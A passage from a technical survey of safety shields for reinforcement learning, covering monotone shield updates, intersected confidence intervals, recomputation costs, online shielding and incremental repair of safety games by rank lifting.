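An optimistic shield takes the minimum over p instead of the maximum. This minimum cannot decrease when the set shrinks, so by the same induction the optimistic risks cannot fall, and the optimistic shield can only lose permitted actions. If the confidence sets contain the true probabilities, the shield computed from the true model permits every action the pessimistic shield permits and no action the optimistic shield blocks. The two treatments of unseen successors are extreme versions of these shields, since a model with only observed successors is the best case the data allow and a model with every successor not yet excluded is the worst.

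The result extends to safety without a time limit. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues build their shield from a table β that assigns each state an upper bound on the probability of ever violating the requirement. The table is valid if it assigns 1 to every unsafe state and if, in every other state, some action keeps the worst-case average of β over the successors at or below the state's own value. Shrinking the confidence sets cannot raise that average, so the old table remains valid for the new model. If the new sets contain the true model, the old shield is therefore still safe, though it may be stricter than necessary.

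Their shield also has memory, in the form of a risk budget that starts at the total tolerated risk. At each step, the agent chooses an action and a budget for each possible successor state. The worst-case average of those budgets must not exceed the remaining budget. Nesting can only lower this average too, so the shield still accepts every choice it accepted before.

In practice, the fallback for states where no action meets the limit creates an exception. In those states, Brorholt and colleagues permit every action whose probability of staying safe is within 0.01 of the best available. Suppose the limit is 0.05 and the two actions in a state have worst-case risks of 0.060 and 0.065. The fallback permits both. If better data lower the risks to 0.049 and 0.055, the first action meets the limit, so the fallback no longer applies and the shield blocks the second action even though its risk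 has fallen.

This matters most at the start of training. In the experiments, the robust shields mostly used the fallback until the first update, while the optimistic shields classified almost every action as safe from the beginning. So the monotonicity result covers only the actions that meet the limit.

### Ordinary intervals are not nested

More data make a Hoeffding interval narrower, but they also move its centre, so one end can move outwards.

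Suppose an action slips with an unknown probability, a slip always ends in a crash, and nothing else can go wrong. The interval has an error probability of 0.01, and the tolerated risk is 0.27.

| Data | Estimate | Margin | Interval | Robust shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 slips in 100 tries | 0.100 | 0.163 | 0 to 0.263 | permits |
| 32 slips in 200 tries | 0.160 | 0.115 | 0.045 to 0.275 | blocks |

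With twice the data, the shield withdraws an action it used to permit. Ordinary sampling variation can explain this. If the true probability is 0.16, one hundred tries should produce about 16 slips, and the two batches, with 10 and 22, are each about 1.6 standard deviations away. A gap that large between two batches occurs roughly once in fifty comparisons. A learned model may have thousands of transitions, and the system compares old and new data on all of them at every update.

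Updating more often doesn't help. If the agent slips on try 101, the upper bound rises from 0.263 to 0.271, and a shield recomputed then blocks the action. If try 102 goes well, the bound falls to 0.269, and recomputing the shield permits the action again.

The Clopper–Pearson intervals that Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use behave the same way. Except when a bound is already at 0 or 1, each slip raises both ends and each success lowers them, so the interval shifts as it narrows. Brorholt and colleagues compute their PAC intervals from the counts at every update, without using the previous intervals. Their LUI intervals can also move outwards when new data contradict the current bounds.

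### Keeping only what all the intervals share

The remedy is to replace each new interval by its overlap with all the earlier ones. If Qₜ is the interval computed at update t, the system uses

Cₜ = Cₜ₋₁ ∩ Qₜ.

In the example, C runs from 0.045 to 0.263 after 200 tries, and the action stays permitted. The intersected sets are nested by construction, so the monotonicity result applies to them.

Research on safe exploration has used this technique for a decade. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) presents SafeOpt, an algorithm designed to find the best setting of a system without trying any whose result falls below a safety threshold. One example is choosing a pattern of electrical stimulation for patients with spinal cord injuries. SafeOpt fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an estimate and an interval for every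 setting, including untried ones. Sui and colleagues intersect each setting's new interval with its earlier ones "for technical reasons". As a result, the lower bounds can only rise, and the set of settings certified as safe can only grow.

Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, applied the idea to an agent that has to travel between states, such as a rover on unknown terrain. A new state counts as safe only if the lower bound on its safety value, inferred from nearby safe states, is high enough and the rover can both reach it and return safely to the previous safe set. They state that the intersection is meant to keep the set of states classified as safe from shrinking. In their setting, transitions are known and deterministic, while each state's safety value is unknown. Applying the intersection to transition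 probabilities, as a robust shield would, is a further step that follows the same logic. *Transductive Active Learning* (2024) still bases its safety proof on intersected intervals.

If all the intervals in a sequence contain the true value, so does their intersection, so intersecting them doesn't increase the error probability. This requires that all the intervals be right at once with the stated probability, not just each one separately. Howard and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, trace the idea in statistics to a 1967 paper by Darling and Robbins.

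*Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) forces growth in another way, by leaving the intervals alone and adding each new safe set to all the earlier ones. A shield could likewise permit whatever any earlier robust shield permitted. This is simpler than intersecting the intervals but can be stricter. Suppose a route has two risky steps, with upper bounds of 0.02 and 0.04 at one update and 0.04 and 0.02 at the next. The worst-case risk of the route is about 0.059 both times, so with a limit of 0.05 neither shield permits it, and nor does their union. Intersecting the intervals lowers the upper bound to 0.02 for both steps and the worst-case risk to about 0.040, so the route is permitted.

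In *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*, Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026) describe a system that proposes a new set of safe states from the accumulated data and checks it against fresh data collected only for that purpose. The new set replaces the old one only if it passes the check and contains every state in the old set. One doubtful state in the old set can therefore block an otherwise better replacement that leaves it out. The certificate covers one check of one proposed set. Without a further argument, Hashimoto and colleagues describe the repeated online procedure only as a practical template.

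### What a shield that cannot shrink gives up

Once an intersected interval excludes the true value, later data cannot correct it. Suppose that in the example the true slip probability is 0.28, above the tolerated 0.27, but the first hundred tries produced exceptionally few slips. The upper bound of 0.263 is then wrong. With ordinary intervals, the error would soon disappear, because 28 slips in the next hundred tries would raise the upper bound to 0.305 and the shield would block the action. With intersection, the upper bound stays at 0.263 permanently while the lower bound rises towards it, so the interval narrows and looks more precise even though it is wrong.

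If slips continue at a rate of 28%, the lower bound passes 0.263 after about 10,900 tries and some 3,000 slips. The intersection becomes empty only then, which proves that something is wrong. A larger error takes fewer tries to detect. If the true probability is 0.4, the intersection is empty after about 480 tries.

If an interval is empty, the robust shield has no distribution to maximise over, so the system needs a rule for that case. In an interval MDP, the shield can also be left with no distribution when no single interval is empty. For example, if an action has three possible successors, each with an upper bound of 0.3, no distribution fits because the probabilities can add up to at most 0.9. *Catoni-style confidence sequences for heavy-tailed mean estimation* (2022) points out that the intersection of a valid sequence of intervals is empty with probability less than the stated error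 probability. An empty intersection is therefore either a chance event with a known bound on its probability or a sign that an assumption has failed.

Howard and colleagues discuss one response, which is to discard the data and start again. The estimate then goes from very precise to almost worthless in a single step, and a robust shield would have to withdraw the action, and possibly many others that lead to it, all at once. A shield that could shrink would probably have withdrawn them earlier and more gradually.

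The assumption most likely to fail is that the environment stays the same. If a floor gets more slippery with wear, an upper bound that was right at first can be wrong a month later, and intersecting the intervals keeps the old bound in force. Howard and colleagues consider the plain intervals more sensible under drift.

If there is a known limit on the speed of change, a compromise is possible. The algorithm in *Safe Time-Varying Optimization based on Gaussian Processes with Spatio-Temporal Kernel* (2024) loosens the old bound by the most that the true value could have changed, and only then compares it with the new one. For slip probabilities, the rule would be

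new upper bound = min(old upper bound + largest possible change, bound from current data).

If the slip probability can rise by at most 0.005 between updates, the bound of 0.263 becomes 0.268 at the next update and 0.273 at the one after. Unless the current data yield a smaller bound by then, the shield withdraws the action. The bound from current data must also allow for drift, because it includes old tries. Sudden changes are harder to handle. *Event-Triggered Safe Bayesian Optimization on Quadcopters* (2023) deals with conditions that switch at unknown times, which changes the set of settings that can be reached safely. It assumes a backup controller is available.

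Intersecting successive intervals is also risky when they have no valid guarantee, because any mistake becomes permanent and the probability of a mistake is unknown. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) reports that, as far as its authors know, all earlier implementations of SafeOpt and its relatives lost their safety guarantee by replacing the theoretically justified interval width with a rule of thumb, usually a constant factor of 2. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) ran SafeOpt with such a rule 10,000 times on a fairly easy test function and found both wrong intervals and unsafe choices. The default LUI intervals of Brorholt and colleagues also have no stated error probability. *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (2019) uses intervals that never widen in its theory, but notes that the plain ones may be used in practice.

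There is also an argument of principle against intersecting, which Howard and colleagues attribute to Jennison and Turnbull: an estimate should depend only on the relevant summary of the data, here the counts. Intersection makes it depend on the order of the data too. Two identical machines that have both recorded 32 slips in 200 tries can end up with different shields because one slipped less often in its first hundred tries.

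A shield that only grows has advantages, however. It never withdraws an action the agent has learned to rely on, and it never leaves the agent in a state where a newly computed shield permits no actions. It also makes it easier to repair an old result instead of computing a new one. If the environment is fixed and the intervals are jointly valid, shrinking the shield has no safety benefit. In the original example, the estimated slip probability after 200 tries is 0.16, far below the limit, and the shield withdraws the action only because of noise in the upper bound.

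Whether to intersect the intervals depends on how far one trusts the assumptions. Intersecting is the better option if the environment is fixed and the intervals are valid together. If the intervals are heuristic or the environment changes, the shield must be able to withdraw permission for an action, because doing so needlessly only reduces reward, while a mistaken permission that can't be withdrawn causes crashes. A system that intersects can keep the ordinary interval as a check. In the example with a true probability of 0.28, the running estimate exceeds the intersected upper bound after about 1,050 tries, roughly a tenth of the number needed for the intersection to become empty. This is weaker evidence than an empty intersection, since an estimate can fall outside a correct interval by chance, but it is enough reason to drop the old bounds for that action and return to the ordinary interval.

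## What does a full recomputation cost, and can it be limited to the states ahead?

The simplest response to new data is to discard the old shield and compute a new one from the updated model, whether the data add permitted actions or remove them. This takes four steps: rebuilding the model, combining it with the safety requirement, solving the result and reading off the sets of permitted actions.

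### The cost of each step

To rebuild the model, the system makes one pass over its transitions and turns their counts into probabilities or intervals. It can skip actions with no new data.

Combining the model with the requirement adds work only if the requirement depends on earlier events. The system then needs an automaton, a small state machine that records the relevant part of the history. In one gridworld that Hamel-De le Court and colleagues used, an agent that steps on a bomb has to reach a medic within ten steps and stay with a medic for one more step. The automaton for this rule has 22 states and the grid has 225, so their product, which pairs every cell with every automaton state, has 4,950. New data affect only the probabilities learned for the 225 cells, so the automaton stays the same, and each probability applies to all 22 copies of its cell.

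The amount of computation depends on the type of shield. In a safety game, the deletion procedure handles each transition once. A probabilistic shield with horizon h needs h sweeps over all the transitions. An interval MDP needs the same h sweeps, but each sweep also includes an optimisation for every state and action to find the worst probabilities that the intervals allow.

Suppose an action has three possible successors with risks of 1, 0.2 and 0, and their probabilities lie in the intervals [0, 0.1], [0.2, 0.5] and [0.5, 0.8]. To find the worst case, the system first gives each successor its lower bound, which leaves a probability of 0.3 to distribute. It raises the riskiest successor to its upper bound of 0.1 and gives the remaining 0.2 to the next riskiest. The worst-case probabilities are therefore 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5, which give a risk of 0.18. For an optimistic shield, the system would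 start from the safest successor instead and get a risk of 0.04. Because the successors' risks change from one sweep to the next, the system may have to sort them again each time, which takes about k log k operations for k successors.

Reading off the permitted actions is cheap, because the last sweep has already produced the risk of every action.

Suppose a model has 100,000 states, five actions per state and four successors per action, for a total of two million transitions. Suppose also that the automaton has 22 states, the horizon is 100 steps, and a processor core performs 100 million simple operations per second.

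| Step | Operations | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the model | 2 million | 0.02 s |
| Form the product | 44 million | 0.4 s |
| Solve a safety game | 44 million | 0.4 s |
| Solve for a probabilistic shield | 4.4 billion | 44 s |
| Solve for a robust shield (intervals) | 8.8 billion | 88 s |
| Read off the permitted actions | 11 million | 0.1 s |

For probabilistic shields, solving takes up nearly all of the recomputation time. A requirement that ignores history would cut the 44 seconds to two. Adding one moving object with 100 possible positions would increase the time to more than an hour, because it multiplies the number of states by 100. The time is linear in the number of states, but that number grows exponentially with the number of objects and features in the model.

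When safety has no time limit, the number of sweeps isn't known in advance. The usual sweeps start from a risk of zero and approach the true value from below, so stopping early underestimates the danger. Pranger and Könighofer's library defaults to solution methods that avoid this error. The shield of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues accepts any valid table of upper bounds on the risk, so an imprecise table makes the shield stricter but not unsafe. They also prove a limit on how much reward the agent can lose when the table is inexact.

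### Measured times

Published timings are patchy. Pranger and Könighofer give none for their library. Heck and colleagues needed less than a second per model to calculate the lowest achievable crash probability for every state. Their largest model, a drone delivery task on a 21 × 15 grid, has about 87,000 states. They ran the model checker Storm on one core of an AMD EPYC 9124 processor with 16 GB of memory.

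In the same drone task, their simulator handled about 2,200 shielded decisions per second, so one recomputation takes less time than 2,200 simulated steps. A system that updates every 1,000 episodes may run up to 100,000 steps between updates. For models of this size, computing time is hardly a reason to keep an outdated shield. Updates were still the slowest operation for Brorholt and colleagues, probably because a step of Q-learning changes only one number in a table.

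Computation time also depends on the algorithm. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (2026), which covers requirements that also limit quantities such as speed, compares three ways of computing the same shield, with a 60-second timeout. Both optimised methods were far faster than the basic one. The method that works in rounds and discards states at the start of each round was the fastest when it could discard many.

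Computing a shield can take much longer for larger problems. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) cites an earlier multi-agent study in which computing a shield with a horizon of only 10 steps took about six hours on a standard notebook. A system that learns its model during training could not repeat that after every update.

### Computing only what the agent may need next

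Könighofer and colleagues propose skipping the complete table and instead calculating risks during operation, only for states the agent may soon reach. *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (2020) presented the idea earlier. The approach relies on the time between decisions, since many agents don't make one at every step. A service robot that has entered a corridor has nothing to decide until it reaches the other end, so the shield can use that time for these calculations.

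The test case is a two-player version of Snake in which each snake moves along corridors and can turn only at crossings. As soon as the agent's snake enters a corridor, the system explores the model forwards from the current state. Only the opponent has choices until the agent reaches the next crossing, so this exploration finds every state in which the agent might arrive there. From each of these states, the system follows all choices of both players for another h turns. It labels each state in the resulting small MDP with its distance from the start, so the graph has no cycles and one backward pass gives the risk of each corridor the agent could take next.

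These risks are averages over the opponent's possible moves. If a corridor carries a risk of 0.2 when the opponent turns left and none when it turns right, and the two turns are equally likely, the calculated risk is 0.1. Once the opponent has turned, the risk is either 0.2 or 0. Könighofer and colleagues therefore recalculate after each of the opponent's decisions if there is time. The transition probabilities have not changed, so the new calculation can reuse values from the previous one.

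They timed 200 of these calculations for each horizon, with snakes of length 10 and 15, on ordinary Intel computers with 16 GB of memory. Up to a horizon of 17 steps, the slowest calculation took less than a second. At 20 steps, the average was still below a second, but the slowest took about three seconds. Near 30 steps, the average exceeded ten seconds and the worst cases took minutes.

Computation time grows exponentially with the horizon because each additional crossing within reach multiplies the number of possible situations. The size of the map matters much less, since the system never explores distant parts of it. Growth would level off once exploration covered the whole model, but online shielding would then have no advantage over a full computation.

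### What this saves when the model keeps changing

With a complete table of risks, every model update also wastes the work of computing entries that the agent never used. With online shielding, an update changes only the probabilities used to build the next small MDP, and it wastes at most the calculation in progress.

The six-hour computation gives a rough idea of the savings, although it came from a different game and machine. If an online calculation takes one second, spending six hours (21,600 seconds) on the full table is worthwhile only if the agent makes more than 21,600 decisions before the model changes. With 1,000 decisions between updates, online shielding would need about 17 minutes of computation, much of it while the agent is moving anyway. If solving the whole model also takes one second, the full table requires less computation whenever the agent makes more than one decision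 between updates.

Könighofer and colleagues recommend the method for changing environments, but they tested it only with an opponent model given in advance, not one relearned during training. A new model would also take effect at the next decision, in the middle of an episode, which raises separate safety questions.

An agent trained with an online shield needs it for as long as it operates, so the computation also continues after training. With a horizon of 15, a simple Q-learning agent never lost a training game through a collision, and it won 96 of 100 test games with the shield, against 54 for an agent trained and tested without one. But the agents did not reliably learn to avoid danger themselves. In a later experiment with a neural network and a more aggressive agent, the agent trained under a shield won 698 of 1,000 games once the shield was removed, while one trained without a shield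 won 870. With a shield during testing, both won just over 900.

### Late answers and short horizons

There is no upper limit on how long an online calculation may take. Könighofer and colleagues recommend the method for settings where the average time between decisions is longer than the average computing time, but an answer can still occasionally come late. At a horizon of 20, the answer would usually be ready for a snake that reaches a crossing after one second, but it would sometimes come two seconds late.

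The agent therefore needs something safe to do in the meantime. A warehouse robot can usually stop at the end of a corridor, but an aircraft can't. In the toy model after the slip, the only way to wait in C is "hold", which may end in a crash. If the agent has to decide at every step, as in the environments of Brorholt and colleagues, it has almost no time to calculate between decisions, and the number of choices within the horizon also grows much faster.

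Shortening the horizon makes the computation faster but leaves out later dangers. Könighofer and colleagues recommend a horizon longer than the distance between any two neighbouring decision points, so that the computation at least reaches the next decision. They also define the threshold relative to the safest action, so the shield always permits at least one action, even when all of them are dangerous.

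That minimum horizon is not always enough. In the crossroads environment, even 75 steps were too few. Looking 100 steps ahead would take little computation there, because a road without junctions adds few states per step. It would be infeasible in Snake, where the slowest calculations took at least three times as long at 20 steps as at 17. At that rate, 100 steps would take longer than any game. Provided the complete model is small enough to store, a full computation handles long horizons much better, because its computation time grows only linearly with the horizon.

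### A smaller model makes every update cheaper

Designers can often shrink the model by leaving out features that don't affect safety. For a delivery drone, *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* gives the temperature and the location of the destination as examples. The agent still sees these features and learns from them, but designers compute the shield without them.

Leaving out variables that don't affect safety can make the model much smaller. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues used a Pacman game whose map has 28 free cells, so the remaining coins can be arranged in up to 2²⁸, or about 268 million, ways. The coins affect the score but not whether Pacman can avoid the ghost, and without them the model has 4,624 states. In one of their media-streaming tasks, dropping the buffer level, which affects only the reward, reduced the number of states from 44,440 to 2,222.

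That twentyfold reduction applies to every later recomputation. Each transition estimate also uses about 20 times as much data, because observations made at different buffer levels now count towards the same transition. This shrinks a Hoeffding margin by a factor of about 4.5, so the robust shield can permit more actions from the same experience.

However, the merged states must behave alike. Suppose a designer leaves out a robot's battery level, but the robot slips more often when the battery is low. The estimated slip probability is then an average that depends on how often the battery was low when the data was collected, and a shield built from it may permit a dangerous action when the battery is nearly empty. More data of the same kind won't correct the mistake. The designer has to put the battery level back into the model, which multiplies the number of states and splits the data among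 them again.

Even the reduced model can be too large. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) therefore describes building the shield in independent pieces on several processor threads. In the six-hour example, the computation covered one opponent, and the system combined the results for several opponents during operation. This avoids multiplying the number of states for each additional opponent, but it can miss dangers that only several opponents together create. For example, it can miss that two ghosts at opposite ends of a corridor trap Pacman, because each ghost considered alone leaves him a way out.

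## How can the winning region be repaired instead of solved again?

Most updates change only a small part of the model. The slip in the toy model added one successor to one action, yet a full recomputation would go through all the states again. An incremental algorithm starts from the old solution and works out what the change affects. A safety game depends on which successors are possible, not on how probable they are, so an update matters only if it adds or removes a successor.

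Adding a possible successor to the model can only shrink the winning region, and removing one can only enlarge it. Shrinking the region correctly is much easier than enlarging it.

### Adding a danger

The deletion procedure ends with a counter of safe actions for every state in the winning region. A system that keeps these counters, along with a mark on every unsafe action, can later resume the procedure where it stopped. When a permitted action gains a successor outside the winning region, the repair takes these steps:

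1. Mark the action as unsafe and lower its state's counter by one.
2. If the counter reaches zero, delete the state.
3. Repeat from step 1 for every unmarked action that might lead to the deleted state.

The marks ensure that an action with two deleted successors lowers the counter only once.

In the original toy model, the counters are 2 for A, 2 for B, 1 for C and 1 for D. The slip makes "hold" in C unsafe, so C's counter falls to zero and the repair deletes C. Two actions can lead to C. One is "hold", which is already marked. The other is "go" in B, so B's counter falls from 2 to 1, and the repair stops without checking A or D.

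This gives the same result as solving the game again. The new winning region lies inside the old one, so every earlier deletion remains valid, and the order of deletions doesn't affect the result.

*An O(n^2) Time Algorithm for Alternating Büchi Games* (Chatterjee and Henzinger, 2011) cites the standard result that finding all the states from which a player can force a visit to a target takes time proportional to the number of transitions leading into those states. The repair time therefore depends on how many states drop out of the winning region, however large the rest of the model is. Each state can drop out only once, so a whole series of such repairs takes about as long as one full solution, plus a small constant for each new successor. If a model with two million transitions gains 10,000 successors one at a time, solving it again after each one takes about 20 billion operations, while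 all the repairs together take a few million.

If a model lists only observed successors and its states stay the same, updates can only add successors, so the repair only has to remove states from the winning region. The repair has to finish before the agent acts again, because the old shield may permit the action that has just become dangerous.

### Why adding states one at a time fails

The toy model's second update removes X as a successor of "go" in C. The obvious repair reverses the deletion rule by returning a state to the winning region if all successors of one of its actions are in the region. "Go" in C now leads only to D, which is in the region, so C rejoins it. That makes "go" in B safe again, and B's counter returns to 2.

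This works because C's safety depends on D, which was already safe. Two other states, P and Q, have one action each. P's action leads to Q, and Q's action leads to P or to a crash, so both states are outside the winning region. If new data rule out the crash, the agent can move back and forth between P and Q forever, so both states become safe.

The reversed rule adds states one at a time, so it can't return P or Q to the region. Each is safe only because of the other, and the rule can't return either one until the other is already there.

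The mistake only makes the shield too strict, but it may permanently keep the agent out of part of the environment. Such loops are also common. In a finite model, an agent that stays safe forever must eventually return to a state it has already visited. If the agent can't be sure of getting from a newly safe area back to the old region, that area must contain a loop.

### Ranks

The remedy is to record how close each losing state is to disaster. A state's rank is the number of steps within which the adversary can force a crash from there. Crash states have rank 0, and states in the winning region have rank ∞ because the adversary can never force a crash. For all states other than crash states,

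rank(s) = 1 + max over actions a of min over successors s′ of a of rank(s′).

The agent picks the action that delays the crash longest, and the adversary picks the successor that leads to it soonest. The deletion procedure that computes the first solution also gives the ranks with almost no extra computation, since a state removed in its third pass has rank 3.

Ruling out a successor leaves the adversary with fewer choices, so the minimum cannot fall, and neither can any rank that depends on it. The old ranks are therefore never too high. To repair them, the algorithm applies the formula again to the state whose action has changed. If the result is higher than the old rank, the algorithm "lifts" the state to the new value and then checks the states that lead to it.

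Before the update, Q has rank 1 and P has rank 2. Once the data rule out the crash, the formula gives Q a rank of 1 + 2 = 3. That raises P's rank to 4, which raises Q's to 5, and the ranks keep increasing forever because there is no longer a crash to limit them.

Lifting therefore needs a bound above which a rank counts as infinite. A state with rank 7 must have a successor with rank 6, which has one with rank 5, and so on down to 0. So a rank of k is possible only if there are at least k losing states that are not crash states. Only P and Q could be such states, so no finite rank can exceed 2. When the formula gives Q a rank of 3, the algorithm raises it to ∞, and the next lift does the same for P. Both states are now in the winning region.

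The total number of ordinary states is always a high enough bound, but in a model with 10,000 of them, P and Q would need 10,000 lifts to get past it. The number of states that were losing before the update is also a valid bound, since removing a danger can't create new losing states. If the bound is too low, the shield can treat a losing state as safe. For example, if a one-way corridor leads to a certain crash after 50 steps, its entrance has rank 50, so a bound of 30 would be too low.

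Chatterjee and Henzinger prove that lifting from the old ranks gives the same ranks as a fresh computation, which can start with rank 0 everywhere and lift until nothing changes. The old ranks are at least 0, so lifting from them can't give lower ranks than the fresh computation. It also can't give higher ones, because the old ranks don't exceed the new correct ranks, and applying the formula to ranks that don't exceed the correct ones never produces one that does.

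Chatterjee and Henzinger's algorithm, published in full in 2014, was the first to keep the solution of such a game up to date as the game changes. It extends a method that Even and Shiloach published in 1981 for tracking distances in a network as links disappear. Chatterjee and Henzinger intended it for designers who add or remove a system's choices while its environment stays the same. In a learned safety game, the agent's actions stay the same and the adversary's choices change. The algorithm still applies if the adversary takes the role of the player trying to reach a target, which here is the set of crash states.

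### What lifting costs

For each action, the algorithm stores a list of the successors that lead to a crash soonest. If a successor disappears and the list still has another entry, the action's rank can't change, and the update takes constant time.

In a model with n states and m transitions, each state's rank can rise at most about n times, and each rise requires checking the transitions into and out of that state. A whole series of removals therefore takes O(n·m) time, which averages O(n) per removal if the series contains about m removals.

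Chatterjee and Henzinger state this bound for Büchi objectives, which require the play to visit a given set of states infinitely often, as when a robot must keep returning to its charging station. Their fastest method for solving a Büchi game from scratch takes O(n²) time, so an average of O(n) per update is much faster. Plain safety games take only O(m) to solve, so n full solutions also take O(n·m). For safety, lifting is therefore guaranteed to be faster only when there are more updates than states. It often takes much less time than the bound allows, but a single update can take far longer than a full solution.

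A simpler repair, which doesn't use ranks, collects the losing states that can reach the changed action through other losing states. It puts them all back and reruns the deletion procedure on them. P and Q both return, and both stay because each now has a safe action. This never takes much longer than a full solution, but it reuses nothing from earlier repairs. Suppose 1,000 connected losing states contain 500 possible crashes, and the data rule these out one by one. The simple repair may examine all 1,000 states 500 times, whereas lifting does nothing when a removed crash wasn't the quickest one available.

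With either method, the agent can safely keep using the old shield until the repair is complete.

### Ranks for a robot that learns from data

Sağlam and colleagues combine lifting with a model learned from data, and they describe their work as the first to do so. They divide the robot's continuous space into grid cells. Their method requires knowing the noise bounds and the limit L, called a Lipschitz constant, but not how the noise is distributed within its bounds.

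The system uses the data to compute two sets of cells for each starting cell and action. The outer set contains every cell the robot might reach. The inner set contains the cells it has some chance of reaching from every point in the starting cell. Suppose the data show that, without noise, an action takes the robot from anywhere in the starting cell to a position between 3.0 and 3.2, and the noise is at most ±0.5. The robot then ends up between 2.5 and 3.7, and it could reach any position between 2.7 and 3.5 from every point in the starting cell. If the cells are 0.2 wide, with boundaries at 2.4, 2.6 and so on, the outer set has seven cells and the inner set has three.

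More data can only shrink the outer set and enlarge the inner one. Overestimating the Lipschitz constant or the noise is safe, but it makes the outer set larger and the inner set smaller. Underestimating either can remove a cell that the robot can actually reach, and that cell is never restored because the bounds never loosen.

The inner set is needed because the game has a Büchi objective. Under real noise, a robot that has a positive chance of reaching a cell and tries infinitely often gets there with probability one. An adversary with a free choice of successor could instead keep the robot away from its goal forever by always picking the same unhelpful cell. The game therefore requires the adversary to pick every cell in the inner set infinitely often if the robot keeps repeating the action.

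The proof that the winning region can only expand also has to cover the inner set. When this set gains a cell, the adversary gains no new moves, because the cell was already in the outer set and therefore already reachable. The only change is that the adversary can no longer avoid the cell forever.

Lifting needs ranks that rise, but a rank that measures the controller's distance from its goal would fall as the data improve. Sağlam and colleagues therefore swap the players' roles and work with this "dual" game, where a rank counts roughly how many goal visits the controller can force. If this number exceeds the number of cells plus the number of goal cells, some part of the play must repeat, so the controller can force infinitely many visits and wins.

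Plain safety is the special case in which every safe state is a goal and the agent cannot leave a crash state. The number of goal visits the agent can force is then the number of steps it can survive. This is the rank of P and Q, so the lifting method also applies to safety.

A safety requirement also makes parts of the method unnecessary. The inner sets aren't needed, because a single crash violates the requirement and a rule about infinite repetition can't prevent it. Sağlam and colleagues also need an extra computation at the end to find the robot's strategy, because solving the dual game produces a strategy for the environment. A shield doesn't need this step, because its permitted actions can be read directly from the winning region.

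Sağlam and colleagues use a conventional solver for the first solution, because lifting from zero would be very slow. Every state might have to rise through the whole range of ranks. They prove that the round in which the solver adds a state gives exactly the rank that lifting would have produced.

### Measured savings

In the experiment with the five sparsely sampled rooms, the robot had to visit a goal infinitely often while avoiding obstacles. After new data arrived for each room, Sağlam and colleagues updated the solution by lifting and also solved the new game from scratch. They used a C++ solver on a dual-core 3.3 GHz machine with 16 GB of memory.

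| Room | Lifting (s) | Full solution (s) | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.69 | 173.37 | 9.3 times |
| 2 | 14.86 | 154.31 | 10.4 times |
| 3 | 11.72 | 162.81 | 13.9 times |
| 4 | 12.79 | 139.54 | 10.9 times |
| 5 | 15.24 | 79.10 | 5.2 times |

Both methods found the same winning regions. Lifting took 73 seconds in total, and the full solutions took almost 12 minutes. In another test, with a single sparsely sampled area on a grid, lifting was up to nearly 100 times faster.

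A further test had many sparsely sampled regions, placed at random, so that the new data changed many parts of the game. At first, an action in these regions could lead to any cell in a 9 × 9 block, compared with a 5 × 5 block elsewhere. The table shows six of the 15 cases. The games have far more states than the grids have cells, because each combination of a cell, an action and an uncertain outcome needs its own states.

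| Grid | Sparse regions | Game states | Lifting (s) | Full solution (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 × 25 | 15 | 332,286 | 0.10 | 40.12 |
| 25 × 25 | 20 | 333,955 | 29.31 | 40.14 |
| 25 × 25 | 25 | 337,026 | 35.82 | 40.23 |
| 35 × 35 | 40 | 709,536 | 0.22 | 121.44 |
| 35 × 35 | 50 | 715,052 | 373.48 | 121.66 |
| 45 × 45 | 75 | 1,225,921 | 0.42 | 256.35 |

Lifting took less than half a second in 12 of the 15 cases, hundreds of times faster than a full solution. It was only slightly faster in two cases and took three times as long in one.

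The number of sparse regions doesn't explain the difference, since the case with 75 of them was one of the fast ones. The number of states that enter or leave the winning region probably explains it. In the fast cases, the new data may have moved few or no states into the winning region, so there was almost nothing to lift. In the slow ones, many ranks probably had to rise to the bound, as those of P and Q do. The slowest case was also unusual in that its first solution took 41 seconds, while the others on the same grid took between 122 and 168.

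These savings would be smaller for a plain safety shield. The full solutions in the tables are slow because solving a Büchi game from scratch means repeating an inner computation many times. A safety game needs only one run of the deletion procedure, which should take seconds at most for a million states.

### When updates go both ways

Many learned models gain successors as well as lose them, for example when a crash shows that the model had wrongly ruled one out. A system with both kinds of update has to keep its ranks up to date.

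In the example of P and Q, while the crash is still possible from Q, Q has rank 1 and P has rank 2. New data then show that P's action may also end in a crash. Both states were already losing, so the repair with counters has nothing to delete, but P's correct rank has fallen from 2 to 1. If the system leaves it at 2 and later data rule out the crash from Q, lifting gives Q a rank of 1 + 2 = 3. This is above the bound, so Q wrongly enters the winning region, even though it leads only to P, where the next step may be a crash. With the correct rank for P, Q would have received rank 2 and stayed out.

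After adding a danger, the system must therefore also lower the ranks of states that were already losing, which it can do by working backwards from the change, starting with the lowest ranks. This gives correct results, but the O(n·m) bound on the total work no longer holds, because it relies on ranks that only rise. If the crash from Q keeps disappearing and reappearing, the two ranks climb to their bound and fall back every time. The running time of a related method for games about long-run average reward, in *Faster Algorithms for Mean-Payoff Parity Games* (2017), also depends on ranks that move in one direction.

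Later research has looked at changes in both directions. In 2024, Sağlam, Schmuck and Tsyrempilon extended Chatterjee and Henzinger's algorithm to games with the infinite-repetition rule. They say their work concentrates on heuristics for updates that are not monotone.

Bouyer, Jugé and Markey (2016), in *Dynamic Complexity of Parity Games with Bounded Tree-Width*, study a stricter form of repair, in which a fixed logical formula updates the solution after each insertion or deletion. This roughly means constant time on a machine with enough parallel processors. They consider this unlikely to be possible on arbitrary graphs, even for simple games such as Büchi games. It is possible if the graph's tree-width, a measure of how far the graph is from being a tree, stays below a fixed limit. A network of corridors with few loops might qualify, but the tree-width of an open square grid equals the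 length of its side, so the result helps little with large gridworlds. The negative result does not rule out repairs that, on an ordinary computer, are usually faster than solving the game again.

### When to solve from scratch

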